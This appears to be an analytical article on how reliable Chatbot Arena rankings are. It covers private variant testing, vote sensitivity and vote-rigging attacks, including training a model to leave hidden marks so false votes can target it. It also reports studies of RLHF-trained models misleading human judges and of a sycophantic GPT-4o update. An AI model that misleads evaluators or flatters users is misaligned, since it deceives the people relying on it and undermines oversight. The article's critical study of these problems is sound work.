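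Training on human approval can make mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training the models on human feedback did not make their answers more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on programming problems. Arena voters have no time limit, but they also have no particular reason to spend ten minutes on a vote.

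Surge AI makes a much stronger claim about Arena itself. It reviewed 500 votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and concluded that Arena rewards confidence and formatting over facts. In one of its examples, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has little more than half the area. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

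The individual examples are convincing, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or how it counted ties. If its reviewers had to pick one of two answers, agreeing with only 48% of votes would be worse than chance and hard to reconcile with the 73% to 83% agreement in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. If they could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", two people choosing at random in the usual proportions would agree only about 29% of the time, and 48% would look less alarming.

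Surge also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it competes with Arena to sell human evaluations to AI developers. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* includes Surge in the market for human training data. Surge's statement that Arena has no quality control is wrong, since Arena removes votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily. But that filter wouldn't catch a sincere voter who believed the answer about the cake pan.

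### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

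The ratings came from ChatGPT rather than Arena, and OpenAI didn't blame them alone. But the trial resembled Arena's method because it tested whether people preferred the new version to the old one. People can like each answer they get from a model and still be worse off for using it, which a single vote cast minutes after the question can't measure.

### Rising standards

Voters' standards can also change while the models stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that developers promise not to change and models with fixed, public weights. This left 2,231 different pairs of models.

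Their reasoning starts from a simple account of a vote. A voter sees quality q_A in one answer and q_B in the other, and has a minimum standard r. The voter clicks "both are bad" if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer, if there is one. A rise in r makes more pairs of answers fail, but doesn't change which of the two is better.

The results for 2024 fit this account well. Over the whole period, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose for all 14 pairs that voters judged at least 50 times both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties stayed level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other. When voters did choose in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end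 as at the start.

Relative preferences were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of these votes fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The exact pace of the rise in rejections is also uncertain, because 92% of the votes are from 2024 and most pairs were in use for only a few months. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

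Harder prompts don't seem to explain the trend. After Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, type, difficulty and length of the prompts, the share still rose by 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts, it rose by 1.30 points a month. However, they couldn't compare votes on identical prompts because the data contain no prompt text. Changes to Arena's website don't explain the trend either, since the share also rose between those changes.

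Individual voters became harsher over time. Among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 percentage points a month for the same voter. (Arena identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people.) Newcomers also became stricter. On the same pair of models, someone who first voted a month later was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. Voters were not stricter right after seeing a strong model in the previous battle, so if better models raised people's standards, they did so gradually.

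Voters may have come to expect more, or they may have got better at spotting mistakes. The second explanation would be good news for Arena, and we can't rule it out from the data. But voters who were better at spotting mistakes should also have picked the stronger model more often, and in 2024 they didn't, which slightly favours the first explanation.

A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of battles in which voters rejected both answers was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so it did not reflect the models' improvement.

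Chen and colleagues used frozen models to correct for the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they measured the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes in battles without that model, then subtracted it from the change in the model's own battles. If the share rises by 8 points elsewhere and by 10 points for one model, only the extra 2 points need an explanation specific to that model. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, at an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction cut the average to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

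Arena could apply the same correction by keeping a few old models in its battles. Fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, because even a frozen model gets new prompts every month.

Rising standards shouldn't change the order of the models, but they can shrink the gaps. Suppose 64% of votes pick a side, and the stronger of two models wins two thirds of those. Its lead is about 75 points if "both are bad" counts as a tie, as it does when Chen and colleagues calculate their own ratings. If only 50% of votes pick a side, the lead falls to about 58 points, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

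### Who votes, and what do they ask?

Little is known about who Arena's voters are. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, but didn't survey them. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but removing them hardly changed the trend in rejections.

Voters became more international during 2024. By January, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. In Chen and colleagues' dataset of votes, which runs to August, English accounts for 57%, Chinese for 11% and Russian for 9%. Their dataset covers only frozen models, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but the difference is large.

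Voters ask varied questions. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of them. Conversations were short, averaging 1.3 turns.

Some topics separate models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations.

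In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of its prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level. The mix has probably become more demanding since May 2026, because the battles inserted into ordinary chats involve longer, harder questions and more coding. That should help models that are good at such work, even if voters' tastes stay the same.

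## Can a developer gain rank by choosing what to submit?

Because voters reward length, tone and formatting as well as correctness, a developer can gain rank by testing several versions of a model on Arena and releasing the one voters like best. Arena permits this, but in April 2025 Meta went further and advertised a high score that belonged to a version it hadn't released.

### The Llama 4 case

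Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduces, reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences. Arena added that Meta's reading of its policy was not what it expected from developers. Arena released the results of more than 2,000 battles, promised to update its rules, and added the downloadable version to the site.

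By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025). The Decoder warned against reading too much into that rank, because the gaps between models were often marginal and some older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, anyone who had chosen Maverick for its Arena score was using a model that voters liked much less than the experimental version. Style explains at least part of the difference, since the experimental version ranked lower once Arena adjusted for tone and emoji.

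A developer that releases the exact version it tested doesn't mislead users in this way, but its rank may still be partly due to testing many versions and keeping the best.

### How many versions did developers test?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to find out how common this was. They assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private variants out of the data it publishes, so the team also wrote a script that started about 150 battles a day on the site from January to March 2025. In each battle the script asked the two anonymous models who had trained them. (Arena drops such conversations, so this shouldn't have affected the ranking.)

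*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private model variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. It reports none from academic labs. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, adds that the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second.

These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity. Other companies build on Meta's Llama models, and such a model may give its name as Llama, so a few of the 27 could belong to another company. Some appeared only once or twice. It is also unclear how many were candidates for the same release. However, the script sampled only a small part of Arena's traffic and could easily have missed other models.

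The sample covers only three months, but developers were probably testing private versions in parallel before then. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a new Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues doubt that a developer could top the table twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* doesn't dispute the count of 27. It denies favouritism, saying that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer submit as many private variants as Arena had room for. LMArena also points out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

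Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, so they had a commercial interest in the result, as did Arena. Their study grew out of a complaint in November 2024 that Cohere's Aya Expanse model was getting too few battles, and they say they learned about the private testing from the conversations that followed. Some of Cohere's variants were experiments for the study.

The two accounts of access are compatible, because all developers could have been allowed to test multiple variants without all of them knowing it. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" this permission, which suggests the existing wording wasn't clear enough. Equal permission also helps some developers more than others, because few can afford to train 27 good versions of a model.

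### How much of the gain is luck?

Singh and colleagues tested the value of a second attempt by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images. They didn't tell Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models were between them.

LMArena replied that the 17-point gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. Each interval was about ±21 points, so the difference has a margin of error of about 30 points, well above the observed gap.

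But this doesn't refute the criticism, which assumes the gap is noise. Two copies of one model can't differ in quality, so a developer who keeps the higher score gains from luck alone. The better objection is that the experiment exaggerates how much luck there usually is. Intervals of ±21 correspond to only about 1,000 votes per copy, and the leading models on the text leaderboard have several times as many.

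The team also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release according to Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

As with benchmark scores, the highest score among identical versions of a model will on average be too high, by 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is 6.3 points.

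| Identical versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

In a simulation based on real Arena data, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case, but they used an approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors, that is too high when N, the number of versions, is this small. The estimates are close enough that this part of the dispute is minor. A gain of 11 to 18 points is small next to a 100-point claim, but it could have moved a model from tenth place to about first in September 2026, when 15 points separated the two positions.

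This kind of gain shrinks after release because the luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones. The gain disappears at once if Arena drops the old votes, but shrinks gradually if it keeps them. In that case, a model rated 14 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000, and it would take about 18,000 new votes in total to bring the error down to 2 points.

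### What if the versions really differ?

In practice, a developer's versions differ. They may come from different training data or settings, and each has its own true Arena score. Singh and colleagues simulated this case too, but their revised paper gives two conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and an appendix. Neither figure appears in their NeurIPS abstract or conference slides.

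The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with Arena's objections, quotes the original claim as a 100-point gain from 20 versions. The lower figure is also more plausible. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires the versions' true scores to have a standard deviation of about 26 points. A 100-point gain from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65, which means two versions picked at random would differ by 73 points on average, a lot for finished candidates for the same release.

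LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen this spread arbitrarily, and that it determines the result. Both points are correct, and the Aya-Vision-32B pair is too little data to settle what the spread should be. But any realistic spread makes the gain larger than luck alone would. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each will on average score 47 points above the typical version. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 are a real difference in how much voters like that version, so more votes will not remove them.

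*Feedback on Figure 7* accepts that real differences persist but denies that they are a problem, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. If one version gives clearer explanations and the developer releases it, users benefit. The argument is weaker if the chosen version mainly uses more cheerful language or writes longer answers. Its higher score still correctly predicts that it will win more battles on Arena, but is weaker evidence of how useful the model will be elsewhere.

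In either case, choosing what to submit distorts the comparison with rivals. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers, one with slightly better models on average. That developer submitted one model and ranked below the other, which tested several and published its highest scorer. Suppose two developers differ only in that one tests 50 versions on Arena and publishes the highest scorer, while the other picks a version without using Arena. With the spread above, the first will end up about 43 points ahead even after the effect of luck has faded, more than the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026.

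Arena initially responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest test score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this response disappointing because a developer can decide what to release after seeing the scores. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Readers could estimate the gain from luck using the number alone, and the unreleased scores would show whether all the variants were good or one stood out.

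### Can developers train on Arena's prompts?

Private variants also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, whereas one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, the share of Arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences restrict their use, and 8.9% went to 41 models with fully open licences. LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the paper had claimed. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only models with fully open licences. In the revised paper, open-weight and fully open models together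 received 38.6%.

Some models appeared in far more battles than others. On 31 January 2025, a private Google variant called "enigma" was in 52 of the 152 battles the script recorded, and another called "goblin" was in 36. The highest daily share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. This comparison is somewhat unfair because Google had 25 models in the sample, so it had many more chances of an unusually busy day, but chance can't explain one model appearing in a third of the battles recorded that day.

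LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Its May 2025 policy also gave new models five times the ordinary weight until they had 3,000 votes. Even if the same rule applied in January, it wouldn't explain enigma's share of battles. With 38 other models, roughly the number of public models in regular use that spring, a new model with five times the weight would be in at most 22% of battles.

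Extra battles don't raise a score directly, because Arena reweights them when it fits the ranking. Singh and colleagues were more worried that the prompts would help developers train for Arena. In the data sent to Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. That is too few for memorised answers to matter much, and Arena limits how often the most repeated prompts count. A developer might gain more by learning what kinds of questions Arena's users ask.

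The team therefore trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps but with different shares of Arena data. The rest of the training data covered instruction following, maths, code and several languages. They then used GPT-4o to judge the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
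|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, a gain that would be worth about 205 Arena points if it carried over to human votes. LMArena replied that there was no evidence that it would, since the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of people. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing many different models and might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

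Singh and colleagues interpret the gain as overfitting, because MMLU scores didn't improve. But a model could become much better at answering ordinary requests without its MMLU score changing, and the Arena data may have been good training material for a chatbot. To distinguish overfitting from real improvement, the researchers would have needed chat prompts from outside Arena. The experiment does show that Arena data is valuable to a developer, so uneven access to it matters.

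### Do retired models distort the scores?

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired in early 2025, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. They call these "silently deprecated". Retirement was slightly more common among open models, at 88% for open-weight and 89% for fully open-source models, compared with 80% for proprietary ones.

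A retired model keeps the record it had when it left. This can distort the ranking if users' questions change afterwards, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that all battles test the same thing. Users' questions did change. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task to see how retiring a model affects the rankings. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second, so B would win 55% of their battles if both tasks were equally common. But if D retires while users are mostly asking for the first task, B will have won nearly 90% of their recorded battles. In the simulation, the retirement left D ranked too low and B too high, and it changed the ranks of the other two models, which had stayed in the battles throughout.

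The simulation shows that the problem is possible, but it uses only four models and an extreme reversal between tasks. With hundreds of models and a gradual change in prompts, the effect on any one score should be smaller. Chiang and colleagues' test of a retired GPT-4 version was fairly reassuring, because the model still did well when they brought it back.

Retirement could also split the models into groups that have never been compared, even through shared opponents, so scores from different groups would not be comparable. Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with too few pairings between them, and the resulting ranking misplaced four. They didn't find such a split in Arena's real data, and it seems unlikely there because each new model is compared with dozens of current ones, which have been compared with the models before them.

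LMArena's reply did not answer the statistical argument, but it promised to mark which models it had retired.

### What has Arena changed?

LMArena published a revised policy on 27 May 2025, about a month after the paper came out. The latest version is almost certainly Arena's undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, because it covers tests of AI agents, which Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of 30 April 2026 did not.

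| Rule | May 2025 | Latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes before a score appears | 3,000, or fewer if the model is already clearly separated from its neighbours | At least 1,000, typically more |
| Warning label after private testing | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, but only if more than 10 models were tested in parallel | "Preliminary" until there are "enough" new votes, however many variants were tested |
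| Limit on private variants | Only Arena's capacity | Only Arena's capacity |
| Withdrawing a private variant | Allowed | Allowed |
| How often models appear | Fixed extra weight for new and top-ranked models | Typically equal for public models, with unspecified adjustments |
| Retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |

The warning label now covers every privately tested model that has too few new votes. This closes a gap in the 2025 rule, which let a developer test ten variants in parallel without getting the label. The new rule is vaguer about how many votes are enough, and it doesn't specify whether votes from before the release still count afterwards. The lower vote minimum also allows more inflation from luck. At 1,000 votes, the best of 50 identical versions would score about 25 points too high, compared with 14 points at 3,000. The label only warns about luck, so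 it doesn't address real differences in how well a version suits Arena's voters.

Arena has also added rules that address the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a public score for an unreleased model must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days. Meta's experimental version could not have kept its place under these rules. The rules are harder to enforce for closed models, because Arena can't inspect what the developer is running and has to rely largely on the developer's word.

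Arena has clearly adopted one of the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, the public list of retired models. It has partly adopted another, fairer sampling. Public models now typically have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena can make exceptions, and it hasn't committed to the recommended method, which gives more battles to the pairs whose results are least certain. Chiang and colleagues had themselves proposed that method in 2024. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can still include a private variant.

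Arena hasn't adopted the paper's other three recommendations. Developers can still withdraw private variants without publishing their scores, although they can no longer stop the test of a model that is already public. Arena sets no fixed limit on how many variants they test, whereas the paper suggested three at a time. Arena also hasn't agreed to retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. Only the first two recommendations would affect best-of-many selection, so without them a developer with enough resources can still do most of what the paper criticised.

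### Who pays Arena?

By June 2026 Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than triple the rate in December. The money comes from evaluations it sells to AI developers and other businesses, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay by usage, so Arena can't count on the same income next year.

Some of Arena's customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. Arena responds that it has "structural neutrality", a phrase that appears in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The structure does offer some protection, because Arena's staff don't grade the answers and the code that turns votes into scores is public. Arena would also risk its business if customers came to believe that ranks were for sale.

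Arena's staff decide how often models appear, when to retire them, and how many private variants a developer may test. Singh and colleagues criticised these decisions, and making the scoring code public doesn't make them neutral. For instance, a strict limit on private variants might annoy the large developers that are likely to be among Arena's best customers. There is no evidence that payments have influenced these decisions, and the private testing in the study took place before the paid service existed.

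Outsiders could check the rankings more easily if they had all the votes. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share 100% of the vote data behind the public leaderboard from that July, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its latest policy, Arena says only that it releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". That fraction could still include every vote, since the platform also collects prompts and answers, but Arena no longer promises this.

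## How few votes can change the ranking?

Arena's leaderboards draw on millions of votes, but the order of two closely matched models can depend on a handful of them. Those votes may be sincere but unrepresentative, careless, or cast deliberately to raise a model's rank.

### Two votes that decided first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small groups of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. Trying every possible group would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

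1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. For two models close to each other in the ranking, estimate how much each vote adds to the gap between them. The estimate uses the slope of the fitted curve, which avoids refitting the model without each vote in turn.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the two models in their current order.
4. Refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

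Every reported reversal is real because step 4 is exact. But step 2 is approximate, so a smaller group of votes might sometimes have been enough to cause the same reversal.

Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of the versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

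Upsets like these have the most influence. If we ignore knock-on changes in the opponents' scores, one vote shifts a model's score by roughly

174 × (y − p) / Σp(1 − p)

Adding one vote changes a model's score by roughly (400/ln 10) × (y − p) / Σp(1 − p) Arena points, where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the predicted chance of a win, and the sum covers all the model's votes. For a model with 4,000 votes against equally strong opponents, another win against such an opponent adds about 0.09 points, and a loss to a model it should beat 95% of the time subtracts about 0.17. Two votes can therefore overturn only a very small lead, so the two GPT-4 versions whose order they reversed must have been almost exactly level.

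### How this differs from sampling error

A confidence interval covers only random variation in the votes, whereas Huang and colleagues picked out the votes that mattered most. When they instead removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, nearly 300 times as many as they had picked out, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, compared with 97 when they removed 0.1% at random.

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If a model has n votes against equal opponents, removing about √n of its wins lowers its lead by one standard error. Erasing a lead of 1.96 standard errors would take about 124 wins out of 4,000 votes (3%), or 620 out of 100,000 (0.6%), although both leads are equally significant. A tiny percentage is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is unreliable, and in the GPT-4 case it mainly reflects a near-tie.

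Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that count models with overlapping intervals as tied. On the same Arena data, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. This result is more useful because readers who allow for the intervals could still be misled. But some models will be close to any cut-off, so some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable.

### Comparison with experts and sport

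Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other voting data and on sports results. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to adding and reversing votes. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader.

| Data | Comparisons | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Share removed | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
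|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 15 |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 6 |
| Arena, image tasks | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 12 |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 3 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 46 |

MT-Bench is the steadiest of the AI rankings, but the comparison can't show why. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reason is its expert voters and carefully designed questions. However, MT-Bench also has only six models, with a clear gap between first and second place, and its small data set raises the share of votes needed to change the leader. When an AI judge replaced the experts, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%), so the experts can't be the whole explanation.

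The basketball finding is also evidence against blaming careless voters. The basketball ranking is based on game outcomes, not votes, yet 17 of nearly 110,000 games decided which team came first.

All of these counts are upper limits, because removing fewer votes may also change the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals on the Arena data, where two were enough, and 179 on the web development data, where Huang and colleagues needed 18. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, which requires the new order to hold even after allowing for uncertainty, and meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average.

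The ranking as a whole was much steadier than its top place. After the 30 most damaging reversals found, Kendall's τ between the old and new Arena rankings was about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of 2,016 pairs had changed order.

Removing an entire model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. They link this to the retirement of old models, but Arena keeps a retired model's past votes, so retirement should be less disruptive than deletion.

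### Careless voters

Arena's users come for free access to chatbots, and some may vote without reading both answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated this by replacing some votes in an Arena data set with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st. With 1%, none of the three moved by more than two places.

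Random votes wouldn't change the order of the models if the data were unlimited, but they add noise to a limited data set. These three models together appeared in under 10% of the battles, or fewer than 2,000 each on average, which gives a 95% interval of at least ±15 points. Shifts of five places in a crowded part of the table could easily happen without any careless voters. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless.

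Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. If Arena dropped everyone who disagreed with the majority on such questions, it would lose many conscientious voters. Zhao and colleagues think comparing each user's overall ranking of the models would work better, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are good, but this requires many votes from each user.

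### Can someone rig the votes?

Arena hides model names, so someone who wants to promote a model has to recognise its answers before voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by the Arena founders Angelopoulos and Chiang, shows that this protection is weak. Models have habits of wording, and a simple program could tell a chosen model's answers from those of other models with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. A model's own developer can make its answers even easier to recognise by training it to leave a hidden mark in its text.

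The researchers then added simulated false votes to Arena's historical data. The simulated attacker voted only in battles where it recognised the chosen model.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because any one model appears in only a small share of battles. The vote counts are probably too low because they apparently leave out mistaken votes. They equal about 1.6% of the prompts, which is roughly how often a given model would appear in battles among 129 models. But the simulation also assumed a 5% false-alarm rate, which should have produced several mistaken votes for every correct one.

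New models are easier targets because they have fewer votes and Arena has often shown them more than other models. Singh and colleagues add that Arena tells developers when a test begins and which code name their model has, which could help a dishonest developer time its votes.

### Why votes on other models matter

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in battles that don't include it. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models also affects the scores of others. Suppose model A has often beaten model C. If false votes raise C's score, A's earlier wins count as wins over a stronger model, and A's score rises too. False votes against a rival ranked just above A also help A by lowering the rival's score.

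Min and colleagues tested how far false votes could raise a chosen model's rank, using about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. An attacker who cast 20,000 false votes, using every battle whether or not the chosen model appeared, raised it by about ten places on average. An attacker who used only the battles with the chosen model gained about four places from the same number of battles. The model rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the battles. Another 100,000 simultaneous honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

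These gains, such as a rise from 92nd place to 82nd, were mostly in the lower half of the table, where many models have similar scores. The main tests also assumed that the attacker knew every model's identity. In a smaller and more realistic test with 25 models, a program guessed the identities correctly nearly 80% of the time, and the average gain fell to between three and five places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies two further methods that don't require recognising any model. Both use a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models.

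The first uses votes that may be honest. If a model is unusually good at one language or subject, extra battles in that area will raise its overall score. Adding up to 10,000 battles in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. No check on voters' honesty would catch this. It could also happen without bad intent, since the mix of languages on Arena has changed a lot as new users arrived.

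The second method is to enter extra models that lose to the chosen model but beat its rivals. Adding ten copies of a carefully selected extra model usually raised the chosen model by one to seven places, and at most 15. Together the two methods moved one model up 45 places. But Arena decides which models to list, so an attacker would have to get its staff to accept ten near-identical entries.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total, so on a leaderboard with 5 million votes it might take 100,000. That estimate is reassuring for models with a long record but much less so for new ones, because their scores depend on a few thousand votes of their own, however many the leaderboard has in total.

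### Defences and what they cost honest users

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking a site with no protection would cost about $440, almost all of it for building the program that recognises the model. Arena has always had some protection, and most of the proposed defences aim to raise the cost of each account or vote.

If users must log in, an attacker needs many accounts, each with a separate email address or phone number. Most honest users already have one of these, so logging in takes them little effort. But people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, and someone with an embarrassing medical problem may not ask about it at all.

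Limits on each account's activity also force an attacker to use more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on normal use, such as the median. A limit set at the median would restrict half of all honest users, especially the enthusiasts who supply much of the data.

Arena could also require a CAPTCHA before each vote, but CAPTCHAs annoy users, and attackers can pay services to solve them. It could instead ignore repeated prompts, forcing attackers to use new ones, which the researchers estimate would cost about $2.20 each. Moving from second place to first would take 45,000 prompts, or roughly $99,000. However, Min and colleagues found that their recognition program also worked on prompts it had never seen, so the real cost could be far lower.

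Anomaly detection looks for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. It works against crude attacks, but an attacker can imitate normal voting in battles that don't matter to the attack. Arena could counter this by publishing slightly altered scores and watching for users whose votes follow them. Larger alterations would catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

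Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradict the existing ranking. At the strictest setting, which threw out every upset when the favourite had more than a 70% chance of winning, their attack still raised the target model six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes for the underdog, which would make it harder for a model with an unfairly low score to recover.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting, since attackers benefit from skipping comparisons. But most Arena conversations end without a vote, and users who must vote to continue may well vote at random.

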